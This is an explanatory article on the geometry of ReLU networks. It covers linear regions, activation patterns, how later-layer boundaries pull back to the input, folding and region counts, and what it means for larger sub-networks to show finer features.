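# How features compose across the layers of a deep network, and why larger sub-networks show finer features

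## Layers, linear regions and three meanings of "fine"

A deep neural network is a chain of simpler functions, called layers, in which the output of each layer becomes the input of the next. An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a photograph and outputs a score for each of its classes, such as "terrier" or "trolleybus". A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the layers until the outputs fit a large set of examples, so the people who build a network do not know in advance what its layers compute. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out, and much of its work is a search for features. These are properties of the input, such as whiskers in a photograph or a negative tone in a film review, that a network represents internally and uses to form its output.

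Researchers can look for features in one layer, in several consecutive layers, or in the whole network, and what they find can depend on that choice. One appealing rule is that small parts of a network show coarse features and large parts show fine ones. To judge this rule, we need to know what a layer does to its input and what "fine" means, since researchers use the word in at least three ways.

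### What one layer does

A layer consists of units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies every number in the layer's input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit is on when its output is positive and off when it is zero. The nonlinearity makes depth useful. Without it, as Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, the layers would collapse into a single affine map, which is one matrix multiplication plus one constant vector.

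Their survey contains a layer small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three units:

$$h_\alpha = \max\{2.3x_1 - 1.9x_2 + 0.6,\ 0\}$$
$$h_\beta = \max\{-0.9x_1 - 0.7x_2 + 4.8,\ 0\}$$
$$h_\gamma = \max\{3x_2 - 5,\ 0\}$$

The sum inside each unit is zero along a straight line in the plane of inputs. For $\gamma$ the line is $x_2 = 5/3$, and the unit is on above it and off below it. With hundreds of inputs instead of two, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space it cuts. So each unit cuts its layer's input space once, into an "on" side and an "off" side.

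For the input (1, 1), the three sums are 1.0, 3.2 and −2, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are on, $\gamma$ is off, and the layer outputs (1.0, 3.2, 0). The activation pattern lists which units are on and which are off, here 110. All inputs with the same pattern form a linear region, and on that region the layer is one affine map, because units that are on pass their sums through unchanged and units that are off give zero. On the straight line from (1, 1) to (1, 2), $\alpha$ turns off at about $x_2 = 1.53$ and $\gamma$ turns on at about 1.67, so the line crosses three regions, 110, 010 and 011. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) represents the regions as a graph, with one node per region and an edge between two regions whose patterns differ in a single entry.

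Three units that can each be on or off allow eight patterns, but this layer has only seven regions. No point of the plane lies on the off side of all three lines. Seven is also the most that any three lines can produce: $n$ hyperplanes cut a $d$-dimensional space into at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\min\{d,n\}} \binom{n}{i}$$

regions, which here is 1 + 3 + 3. The bound reaches the full $2^n$ only when the input has at least as many dimensions as the layer has units.

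The local rule inside a region has a standard summary, the Jacobian, which is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. In region 110 it is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2.3 & -1.9 \\ -0.9 & -0.7 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Moving from (1, 1) to (2, 1), which lies in the same region, changes the output by exactly the first column of the Jacobian, (2.3, −0.9, 0). In region 011, the Jacobian's first row is zero and its last row is (0, 3). The Jacobian is constant within a region and usually jumps at the border.

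Two regions with different activation patterns can share one affine map, so the number of regions depends on how a region is defined. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in the literature. One small network of theirs has seven regions if we count all activation patterns, five if we leave out patterns that occur only on a line or at a point, and three if we count only the distinct affine pieces of the final function. The activation-pattern definition, which Huchette and colleagues adopt, is the natural one for questions about layers because it distinguishes regions by what every unit does, including units whose effect later cancels out.

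### Runs of layers

A sub-network is any unbroken run of layers, from a single layer to the whole network, taken as a function of its own input. A three-layer network contains six of them: layers 1, 2 and 3 alone, layers 1–2, layers 2–3, and all three together. A twelve-layer network contains 78. Every one has its own activation patterns, which now list all the units in the run, and so its own linear regions and its own Jacobian. For a run of $L$ ReLU layers the Jacobian is a product,

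$$J = D_L W_L \cdots D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1,$$

where $W_\ell$ holds the weights of layer $\ell$ and $D_\ell$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The weights stay the same for all inputs. Only the ones and zeros change from region to region.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, call the regions polytopes and the activation pattern of a run of layers its spline code. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, also give every run of layers its own regions, and extend the idea to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Transformers generally use smooth nonlinearities instead of ReLU, so their regions are only approximate. The Jacobian still exists, but it changes gradually from input to input, whereas a ReLU network's Jacobian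 is constant within each region and changes abruptly at the boundaries.

A partition is a division of a space into regions. Partition B refines partition A if every region of B lies inside one region of A. In the three-unit layer, for example, the lines of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ cut the plane into four regions, and the line of $\gamma$ splits three of them, which gives the seven regions. Comparing different layers is harder because they have different input spaces. The regions of layer 2 divide the outputs of layer 1, so to compare them with the regions of layer 1, we must first map their boundaries back to a common space, where they may be bent.

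### What might stand for a feature

A realistic network has an enormous number of regions, and most of them mean nothing to a human reader, so a region alone is not a feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticizes researchers for using "feature" to mean both an internal component of a network and a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. It is easiest to call the property the feature and then ask which mathematical object represents it. Walker and colleagues require that the network form a common representation for inputs that share the property and that this representation influence the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, similarly requires a structure in activation space that both predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it, but leaves open what form the structure takes.

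Three definitions of a feature matter for comparing small and large sub-networks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) examines the most common one, that a feature is a direction in activation space, the space of a layer's possible outputs. Black and colleagues instead associate features with groups of neighbouring linear regions, on which the network applies similar affine maps. Walker and colleagues condense the Jacobian at each input, which describes the local linear map, into one vector called the centroid, and identify features with directions among these centroids.

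The literature has longer lists, such as the one in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026): single neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements and circuit components. Much of that list consists of directions. A single neuron is a direction along one axis of activation space, and a dictionary element is a direction learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary.

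### Three meanings of "fine"

One division of the input can be finer than another because it has more regions, as when $\gamma$ joins $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A feature can be finer because it stands for a narrower concept, as "terrier" is finer than "dog" and "dog" is finer than "animal". It can also be finer because it concerns a smaller patch of the image, as an edge is finer than the object it belongs to.

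Which layers count as finer in GoogLeNet, an image classifier also called InceptionV1, depends on which meaning of "fine" is used. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) ranked its units by how well each one distinguished wheeled vehicles from all other classes. Some units in a later layer picked out that group specifically, while those in an early layer separated only broader groups. The researchers also trained linear classifiers on the responses of individual layers and found that early layers could already separate broad groups almost as well as the output layer, while narrow groups needed deeper layers. The later layers are therefore finer if "fine" refers to how narrow a concept is.

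The order is reversed for spatial detail. According to the dimensions that Black and colleagues give, the late layer inception5a represents the photograph as a 7 by 7 grid with 832 numbers in each cell, which is too coarse for a short edge to have its own cell. Vision transformers, a newer architecture, show a similar progression in what their features depict. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), human annotators labelled about 6,600 features from all the layers of three vision transformers. Colours and lines were typical of early layers, and whole objects became more prominent later. *LSA-PAST* (2026), a paper on image recognition, describes early layers as capturing "fine-grained appearance cues", while Alsallakh and colleagues place the separation of "fine-grained groups" in deeper layers. These claims are compatible because the first is about texture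 and the second is about types of dog.

Counting regions gives yet another answer, because the count depends on where the run of layers ends as well as where it starts. Black and colleagues plotted the boundaries that all layers from inception5a to the output cut into a flat slice of inception5a's input space. They note that there would have been many more if they had started from the earlier layer inception3a. The earlier start gives more boundaries simply because more layers follow it. Whether inception5a is "finer" than an early layer therefore depends on which sense is meant and, for regions, which run of layers is counted.

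### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Walker and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to decide whether a point in the plane lies inside or outside a star-shaped polygon. The boundaries of the second hidden layer's units ran along outer edges of the star and marked off three broad sectors outside it. Those of the third layer traced the polygon's edges in full. In discussing this network they say that centroids of the whole network serve to study its finest features, and centroids of a single layer its coarser ones. The discussion contains two separate claims:

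Claim A: a larger sub-network gives finer features than a single layer.

Claim B: early layers are coarse, and later layers refine or combine what the early ones found.

Claim A compares nested runs of layers, such as layer 2 with layers 1–3, while Claim B compares different layers, such as layer 2 with layer 3. The star network fits both claims, so it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for the other.

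Suppose a network's first layer has a hundred units and its second layer has one. The second layer alone can split its input into at most two regions, so it is far coarser than the first by number of regions, and B fails. The two layers together still divide the input at least as finely as the first layer does, because each of their combined activation patterns includes a first-layer pattern. For activation patterns, A is a theorem, and it holds for untrained networks with random weights as well as trained ones.

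In the opposite case, a network's hidden layers behave as B predicts, with the first separating dogs from cars and the next separating terriers from spaniels, but its output weights are all zero. The Jacobian of the whole network is then zero everywhere, so a search for features among its local linear maps would find none, fewer than the same search in the second layer alone. A milder version is easy to produce. When Walker and colleagues coloured pictures of clothing at random, a linear classifier could read the colour from the activations inside the network, although colour was useless for the task. The classifier could read colour from the centroids of the layers that followed only to the extent that colour helped to predict the type of clothing. A description of a longer run of layers can therefore lose a distinction that one layer holds, so A needs separate evidence when it is about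 features rather than activation patterns. B needs evidence in every sense of "fine", since training could in principle arrange the layers either way.

What an interpretability researcher reports depends partly on which component they choose to study. For a photograph of an aircraft, Walker and colleagues computed centroids of a vision transformer twice, once from the input to a hidden layer and once from the input to the output. The aircraft's windows showed up only in the second picture. This is a single image judged by eye, but someone who had stopped at the hidden layer would have had no reason to list windows among the network's features. The layer also matters in language models. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which linear methods for reading or steering sentiment worked best in the middle layers and less well towards the end. They argue that a claim about linear representation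 is well defined only for a stated model, location in the network, definition of the feature and dataset. A direction that works for reading or steering a feature may also be only part of how the model encodes it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of refusal, a chat model's tendency to turn down certain requests. Researchers have found one direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but the model may still encode refusal across several layers and components.

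## How a later layer's boundaries are carried back to the input

Cuts from different layers are usually compared in the network's input space. The pullback, or preimage, of a later boundary is the set of all network inputs that the earlier layers map onto that boundary. *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) defines a "bent hyperplane" as the preimage of a flat boundary from layer 2 or later. It is bent in the sense that it consists of flat pieces that meet at angles.

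*The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019) defines the pullback of a layer's boundaries into the input space of any earlier layer, not just the input space of the whole network. Studying a sub-network requires this. To study layers 5–8, for example, we pull the boundaries of layers 6, 7 and 8 back only as far as the input of layer 5.

### One flat piece per region

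The construction works forward, one layer at a time. The hyperplanes of layer 1 cut the input space into regions. Inside a region $\omega$ no layer-1 unit switches, so layer 1 acts there as a single affine map, $h = A_\omega x + b_\omega$. A layer-2 unit with weights $w$ and bias $c$ switches where $w \cdot h + c = 0$. Substituting the affine map gives

$$w \cdot (A_\omega x + b_\omega) + c = 0, \qquad x \in \omega,$$

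or, with the terms in $x$ collected,

$$(A_\omega^\top w) \cdot x + (w \cdot b_\omega + c) = 0.$$

This is the equation of a hyperplane in the input space. Its coefficients are $A_\omega^\top w$, which *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (Drammis, Berwick and colleagues, 2024) calls the unit's effective weights in $\omega$. Only the part of the hyperplane inside $\omega$ belongs to the pullback, because a different affine map applies outside.

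Doing this for every region and every layer-2 unit produces a finer partition. Layers 1–2 together are affine on each new region, so the same substitution works for layer 3, with $A_\omega$ now their combined Jacobian. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) turn this procedure into a proof by induction in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness*. Each region of the first $i$ layers is the overlap of a region of the first $i-1$ layers with the pullback of a region of layer $i$. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) builds the partition in the same way.

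Sometimes the hyperplane misses $\omega$, so the unit is either on or off throughout the region and the region is not split. Drammis and colleagues point out that the affine map on the region can change from one layer to the next even when the region's boundary does not.

### A network with three units

A very small network shows every step. Layer 1 has two units and layer 2 has one:

$$h_1 = \max\{x_1, 0\}, \qquad h_2 = \max\{x_2, 0\}, \qquad g = \max\{h_1 + h_2 - 1,\ 0\}.$$

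The boundaries of layer 1 are the two axes, which divide the plane into quadrants. The boundary of $g$, in its own input space, is the straight line $h_1 + h_2 = 1$. Substituting the output of layer 1 in each quadrant gives four different equations:

| Quadrant | Output of layer 1 | Equation of the boundary | Piece in the input plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 > 0,\ x_2 > 0$ | $(x_1, x_2)$ | $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ | segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) |
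| $x_1 > 0,\ x_2 < 0$ | $(x_1, 0)$ | $x_1 = 1$ | ray running down from (1, 0) |
| $x_1 < 0,\ x_2 > 0$ | $(0, x_2)$ | $x_2 = 1$ | ray running left from (0, 1) |
| $x_1 < 0,\ x_2 < 0$ | $(0, 0)$ | $0 = 1$ | none |

The boundary splits three of the quadrants in two and leaves the fourth whole, so the four quadrants become seven regions. The regions' activation patterns, with the units in the order $h_1$, $h_2$, $g$, are 110, 111, 100, 101, 010, 011 and 000. The pattern 001 cannot occur because the sum inside $g$ is −1 when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both off, which keeps $g$ off too.

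The same result can be seen in layer 2's input space. Layer 1 never outputs a negative number, so network inputs can reach only the segment of the line $h_1 + h_2 = 1$ between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Layer 1 flattens the lower right quadrant onto the horizontal axis. Every input of the form $(1, x_2)$ with $x_2 < 0$ lands on (1, 0), so that endpoint of the segment corresponds to a whole ray of inputs. The lower left quadrant collapses to the origin, which is not on the line.

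These collapses restrict every later layer. In the lower right quadrant, the output of layer 1 depends only on $x_1$, so additional units in layer 2, or units in a third or fourth layer, can cut that quadrant only along vertical lines. In the lower left quadrant, the output is constant, so later layers cannot cut it. How finely later layers can divide a region therefore depends partly on how many dimensions survive in it. Drammis and colleagues examine this effect in larger networks by listing the regions layer by layer.

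The bias of −1 also matters. If it were +1, the sum inside $g$ would always be positive, and $g$ would add no boundary. If it were 0, the equation would be $h_1 + h_2 = 0$, which holds throughout the lower left quadrant, so the "boundary" would fill a whole region. Grigsby and Lindsey call a network transversal if its boundaries cross the earlier regions cleanly, which rules out this case. They prove that almost all choices of weights and biases give a transversal network, so the exceptions have probability zero if we draw the parameters from a continuous distribution. Leaving out the biases can still produce an exception, because every layer-2 sum is then exactly zero wherever all the layer-1 units are off.

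### Bends and closed loops

At (1, 0) the boundary of $g$ turns from the diagonal $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ to the vertical $x_1 = 1$. The turn happens on the line $x_2 = 0$, where $h_2$ switches off and drops out of the effective weights, which change from (1, 1) to (1, 0). Balestriero and colleagues give the angle $\theta$ between two adjoining pieces with effective weights $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ as

$$\cos\theta = \frac{|\alpha \cdot \alpha'|}{\|\alpha\|\,\|\alpha'\|}.$$

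Here the cosine is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the angle is 45 degrees. The formula doesn't include the bias, so changing the bias from −1 to −2 moves the two corners to (2, 0) and (0, 2) without changing either angle.

Balestriero and colleagues also conclude that boundaries bend more sharply where few units are on. Suppose $k$ layer-1 units are on, their weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and the layer-2 unit weights them equally. When one of them turns off, the boundary turns by an angle whose cosine is $\sqrt{(k-1)/k}$. That is 45 degrees for two units, about 18 degrees for ten and about 6 degrees for a hundred. In a wide layer with many units on, each unit contributes little to the sum, so switching one barely turns the boundary.

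The boundary has to continue after a bend because the sum inside a unit is a continuous function of the input, so it cannot be 0 on one side of an edge and −1 immediately across it. An illustrated blog post by the trading firm Jane Street suggests instead that a second-layer line might end at a region where all first-layer units are off and the second-layer bias is −1. The lower left quadrant of the example is such a region, but the boundary of $g$ stays at least $1/\sqrt{2}$ (about 0.7) away from it, so the line does not end there.

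In the plane, a boundary without endpoints either runs off to infinity, like that of $g$, or closes into a loop. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* includes a drawing of a loop. Three first-layer lines produce seven regions, and a single second-layer unit cuts six of them with a ring of six segments, making thirteen regions in all. The region in the middle of the ring stays whole because all three first-layer units are off there, so the second layer receives a constant input.

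Whether a boundary can form a closed loop depends on the width of the layers. Grigsby and Lindsey give a new proof of an earlier theorem that if no hidden layer has more units than the network has inputs, every decision boundary is either empty or unbounded. With two inputs and only two first-layer units, the boundary of $g$ could not have enclosed a region, whatever the weights. The network in the drawing has two inputs and three first-layer units, the minimum that allows a closed loop. For a network with a single hidden layer that has one more unit than there are inputs, they show that each side of a transversal boundary has at most one bounded piece.

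### Folding

Layer 1 of the worked example squashes three quadrants. A layer can also move several regions to the same place without squashing them. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes this as folding, and its first example replaces $x_1$ and $x_2$ by their absolute values. Four ReLU units are enough to compute this map, since $|x| = \max\{x,0\} + \max\{-x,0\}$. It lays all four quadrants on top of one another, like a sheet of paper folded along both axes. If a unit in the next layer switches where $|x_1| + |x_2| = 1$, its boundary is copied into each quadrant of the input plane, and the four copies form a diamond.

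Folding is easiest to follow on a line. The tent map

$$T(x) = 2\max\{x, 0\} - 4\max\{x - \tfrac{1}{2},\ 0\}$$

rises from 0 to 1 on the left half of the interval [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the right half. It uses two ReLU units, and the factors 2 and −4 can go into the weights of the next layer. The interval folds at 1/2 and each half stretches to full length. A second, identical layer folds the result again at 1/2, so its breakpoints are the inputs with $T(x) = 1/2$. On the left half, $2x = 1/2$ gives 1/4. On the right half, $2 - 2x = 1/2$ gives 3/4.

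After two layers there are four affine pieces, $4x$, $2 - 4x$, $4x - 2$ and $4 - 4x$. Setting each of them equal to 1/2 gives the breakpoints that the third layer adds:

| Number of layers | New breakpoints | All breakpoints between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4, 3/4 | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 | 1/8, 1/4, 3/8, 1/2, 5/8, 3/4, 7/8 |

The three layers are identical, and each has one breakpoint in [0, 1], at the middle of its own input. The first two layers fold the interval into four sheets, so the third layer's breakpoint pulls back to four separate points in the network's input. The boundary of one unit therefore need not be connected.

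Montúfar and colleagues generalize this construction by summing $p$ ReLU units with alternating signs, which folds a line into $p$ overlapping segments. They apply such a fold to every input coordinate. The tent map is the case of two units, stretched by a factor of two. A small enough change to the weights shifts the breakpoints but does not remove any of the regions.

Such constructions prove that a network can fold its input, but it is harder to establish whether trained networks do. Montúfar and colleagues looked for folds in a trained network by taking two examples that activated a hidden unit to a similar degree and altering one until the unit's output was identical for both. They treat the pair as points in two regions that the unit maps to the same place. A fold that copies a later layer's boundaries requires every unit in the folding layer to give the same output for both points.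 Matching one unit is a weaker condition, because a single unit gives the same output along an entire hyperplane even in a network that folds nothing.

Repeated cuts are easy to see in networks that receive a periodic version of their input. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, trained two small ReLU networks to reproduce the brightness of an image from pixel coordinates. One received the plain coordinates and the other a periodic encoding of them, made from piecewise linear versions of sine and cosine. In the network with the encoding, the boundaries of some units recurred at regular intervals across the image. The researchers attribute this to the encoding, which by design wraps the coordinates around before they reach the first ReLU layer. In the network without the encoding, all ten first-layer boundaries crossed the image, but only four of the ten units in the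 last layer had a boundary there.

### Listing all the regions

The recursion can also be run as an algorithm. Jane Street's version goes through each region of the previous layer and tests every on/off pattern of the new layer there. The firm's first layer has eight units and two inputs, so it can divide the input space into at most 37 regions. A second layer of eight units has 256 patterns, so the second layer alone needs up to 9,472 tests, and most of the patterns tested are impossible.

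*Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) describes a method that avoids most of this work by adding one unit at a time. For each region found so far, a linear program (a standard optimisation routine) checks whether the new unit's hyperplane passes through the region. If it does, the search continues separately on each side; otherwise, the region stays whole and the search moves on to the next unit. For a deeper network, the method computes each region's affine map, substitutes it into the next layer and starts the search again inside that region.

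An exact list makes it possible to check the usual shortcut, which is to feed many random inputs through the network and collect the activation patterns that occur. Balestriero and LeCun compared the two methods on single layers with random parameters and gave both the same computing time. For a layer of 128 units they found:

| Input dimensions | Regions by enumeration | Regions by sampling | Share found by sampling |
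|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 127 | 127 | 100% |
| 4 | 4,271 | 3,288 | 77% |
| 8 | 386,566 | 136,748 | 35% |

Random sampling finds large regions easily but misses small ones, so its errors are systematic. For instance, it will overestimate the volume of the smallest region. A regular grid can also miss any region that fits between its points. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) uses a grid to draw the regions of networks with two inputs, where a dense grid is practical. In the table, sampling already finds only about a third of the regions with eight inputs, and a small greyscale image has several hundred inputs.

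Exact enumeration becomes impractical when there are too many regions to list. According to Balestriero and LeCun, and to Drammis and colleagues, the time it takes grows only in proportion to the number of regions, but that number can be enormous. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, which have 784 inputs, a first layer of a hundred units can divide the input space into as many as $2^{100}$ regions, or about $10^{30}$. A program that listed a billion regions per second would need about forty trillion years for this layer alone. Drammis and colleagues split the work among many processors, which is straightforward because each region can be subdivided independently. This makes it possible to enumerate the regions of larger networks than earlier studies could handle, but not $10^{30}$ regions.

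Counting the regions without listing them is also hard in general. Stargalla and colleagues prove that for networks with two hidden layers, even roughly approximating the number of regions is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. They translate a logical formula into a network that has exactly one linear region if no assignment satisfies the formula, and at least two if some assignment does. With $k$ copies of the network side by side, there is still one region in the first case but at least $2^k$ in the second, so even a crude estimate would be enough to tell whether the formula is satisfiable. The theorem covers the four of their six definitions of a region that are based on pieces of the final function instead of activation patterns.

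### Looking at a plane

Researchers who want exact boundaries in a large network usually compute them only on a two-dimensional plane through the input space. SplineCam, software by Humayun and colleagues, starts from a polygon in this plane, which often passes through three images from the dataset. The hyperplanes of layer 1 meet the plane in straight lines. The program finds where these lines cross, joins neighbouring crossings into a graph, and searches the graph for the smallest closed loops, each of which encloses one region. It then computes each region's affine map, uses the formula above to pull the layer-2 boundaries back into the polygon, and repeats the procedure for every further layer.

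The plane makes the problem manageable because $n$ lines have at most about $n^2/2$ crossings, however many pixels the images have. For a single layer of 1,000 units with 8,002 inputs, SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions. Humayun and colleagues first replaced VGG16's max pooling with averaging, which is linear and so adds no boundaries. Max pooling passes on the largest of several neighbouring values, so it adds a boundary wherever a different value becomes the largest. The regions they drew therefore belong to a slightly different network from the one people use.

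*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* provides an independent check on pictures of this kind. It proves that the regions of a fully connected ReLU network have on average at most $2d$ neighbours, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, and that the average approaches this limit as the network grows. For a plane the limit is four, and Humayun and colleagues measured an average of four corners per region in all four of the digit and clothing classifiers they compared.

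A planar slice can hide the connections between boundaries and miss some boundaries entirely. The diamond $|x_1| + |x_2| = 1$ shows this one dimension down, with a straight line in place of the plane. The line $x_2 = 1/2$ meets the diamond at $x_1 = -1/2$ and $x_1 = 1/2$. Someone who saw only this line might take the two points for unrelated boundaries, although they belong to one connected loop. The line $x_2 = 2$ misses the diamond. Similarly, two curves in a SplineCam picture may be parts of one surface that joins up outside the plane, and most regions of a large network never meet the plane. A region that meets the plane appears as a single polygon, because linear regions are convex. But the polygon's size doesn't reliably indicate the region's size, since the plane may cut through only a corner.

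The choice of plane also determines which inputs appear. Every point on a plane through three photographs is a weighted mixture of those photographs, and most such mixtures don't resemble any image in the dataset. Humayun and colleagues turned their planes in random directions around a fixed image and found that summary statistics of the regions varied little. They suggest that one slice may be enough to describe the partition near that image. This gives some support for using a slice to estimate averages, such as the typical size of a region, but the slice can still miss an individual boundary that matters for a feature. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists an efficient extension to slices of more than two dimensions as future work.

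### Smooth units, attention and normalisation

Everything so far is exact for networks built from affine maps and piecewise linear functions. Huchette and colleagues note that convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image, are a special case of fully connected ones. They also note that extra units can reproduce the skip connections that carry a layer's output past the next layers in residual networks. Transformers fall outside the class.

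Many of them use a smooth nonlinearity such as GELU, which multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $z$. The slope of GELU is about −0.08 at $z = -1$, exactly 0.5 at 0 and about 1.08 at 1, whereas the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at 0. The inputs with $z = 0$ still form a well-defined surface with a pullback, but the local linear rule changes gradually across a band around that surface instead of abruptly at it. Multiplying the unit's weights and bias by ten makes the band ten times narrower, so some units are much closer to an on/off switch than others.

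Attention, the operation that passes information between the words of a text in a transformer, computes a weighted average of vectors from different positions. This would be a linear map if the weights were fixed, but they also depend on the input through the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Huchette and colleagues point out that softmax is not piecewise linear. An attention layer therefore has no regions on which it is exactly affine, and the boundaries of later units become curved surfaces when they are carried back through it.

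Normalisation rescales the activations at each position by a measure of their overall size. A simple two-dimensional version divides $x$ by its own length. Suppose a later unit switches where the first normalised coordinate equals 1/2. The boundary is a straight line in the unit's own input space, but its pullback is the two rays from the origin at 60 degrees to the $x_1$ axis. In three dimensions, the pullback is a cone. By contrast, batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, uses fixed averages once training is over, so it is an affine map and leaves the regions of a ReLU network exact.

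For a transformer, we can still substitute the Jacobian at one input $x_0$ into the boundary formula. With $F$ for the earlier layers and $J$ for their Jacobian at $x_0$, it becomes

$$w \cdot \big(F(x_0) + J\,(x - x_0)\big) + c = 0.$$

If $x_0$ lies on the curved boundary, this is the flat surface tangent to the boundary at $x_0$. Otherwise, it is an estimate of where the boundary would be if the local rule continued to hold, and it can be badly wrong far from $x_0$. We can also group inputs by the sign of each unit's sum, as in a ReLU network. The groups are still well defined, but two inputs in the same group no longer share one affine map, so we have to measure how much their local rules differ in each model.

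## Why a longer run of layers divides the input more finely

For activation patterns, claim A follows from the definition of a pattern. Within a given network, the pattern of layers 1–3 lists the units of all three layers, so it contains the pattern of layers 1–2. Two inputs with the same pattern in layers 1–3 therefore also have the same pattern in layers 1–2. Every region of layers 1–3 thus lies inside a single region of layers 1–2, which means that the partition from layers 1–3 refines the one from layers 1–2.

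The argument also works when the longer run starts earlier. Layers 1–3 contain layers 2–3, but the two runs have different input spaces. To compare them, we group the network's inputs by the pattern each produces in layers 2–3. The pattern in layers 1–3 again contains the pattern in layers 2–3, so the longer run either splits these groups further or leaves them unchanged.

In the three-unit network of the previous section, layer 1 divides the inputs into four quadrants, and layer 2, which consists of the single unit $g$, divides them into two groups. Together, the two layers produce seven regions. Each quadrant is made up of the regions whose patterns share the same first two entries, and each group is made up of the regions whose patterns share the same last entry. The group in which $g$ is on contains the regions 111, 101 and 011, where the network computes $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, $x_1 - 1$ and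 $x_2 - 1$ respectively. The inputs that a later layer groups together therefore do not always form a single linear region of the network.

Both partitions must divide the same space, because otherwise the longer run of layers can have fewer regions than the shorter one. Suppose a network has one input, two units in layer 1 and ten units in layer 2. Layer 2 alone can divide its two-dimensional input space into up to 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions. Layers 1–2 together can divide the input line into at most 33, because layer 1 cuts the line into at most three intervals and layer 2 cuts each interval into at most eleven. Layer 1 maps the input line to a bent line in the plane, which misses many of layer 2's regions.

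The proof doesn't depend on ReLU, since attaching any extra yes-or-no label to each input would also refine the partition. A new unit that is on for every input adds an entry to each pattern but doesn't split any region. We also can't use the proof to rank runs that only partly overlap, such as layers 1–2 and layers 2–3, since neither pattern contains the other.

### How many regions are possible

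The number of regions a longer run adds depends on its weights. A single layer of $n$ units with $d$ inputs can produce at most as many regions as $n$ hyperplanes can. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, this maximum is close to $n^d/d!$, or about $n^2/2$ for two inputs. Almost any choice of weights reaches the maximum, because only coincidences reduce the number of regions, such as parallel lines or three lines through one point in the two-input case.

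Deep networks can have far more regions. Montúfar and colleagues prove that a network with $d$ inputs and $L$ layers, where layer $i$ has $n_i \ge d$ units, can have at least

$$\big(\lfloor n_1/d \rfloor \times \lfloor n_2/d \rfloor \times \cdots \times \lfloor n_{L-1}/d \rfloor\big)^d \times R(n_L, d)$$

regions if we choose the weights well. The half-brackets mean rounding down, and $R(n_L, d)$ is the maximum for a single layer of $n_L$ units with $d$ inputs. The proof uses the folding construction from the previous section, in which each layer shares its units out among the inputs. The part before $R$ is the number of sheets that the first $L-1$ layers lay on top of one another. The last layer cuts the folded stack into $R(n_L, d)$ pieces, and each piece reappears on every sheet.

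For two inputs and three layers of ten units, the formula gives 25 × 25 × 56 = 35,000 regions. A single layer of 30 units has at most 466. Any network with 30 units has at most $2^{30}$ regions, about a billion, because that is the number of possible patterns.

The tent map, which folds the interval [0, 1] in half and stretches it back to full length, shows where depth begins to pay. Each layer has two units and doubles the number of pieces:

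| Layers of 2 units | Pieces made by the tent map | Pieces the same layers can make (at least) | One layer with as many units (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,536 | 21 |

The tent map produces more pieces than the single layer once it has three layers. Its layers could produce even more, but one of the two units in each layer switches at 0, the edge of the interval, so its breakpoint doesn't divide the interval. Moving that breakpoint inside the interval in the last layer gives three pieces on each of the four sheets, for a total of twelve.

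These numbers depend on well-matched weights. If we halve the two weights of the tent map, it becomes $\max\{x, 0\} - 2\max\{x - \tfrac{1}{2}, 0\}$, which rises to only 1/2. The next layer's input then never exceeds 1/2, so its unit with a breakpoint at 1/2 never turns on. A stack of these layers therefore has two pieces at any depth.

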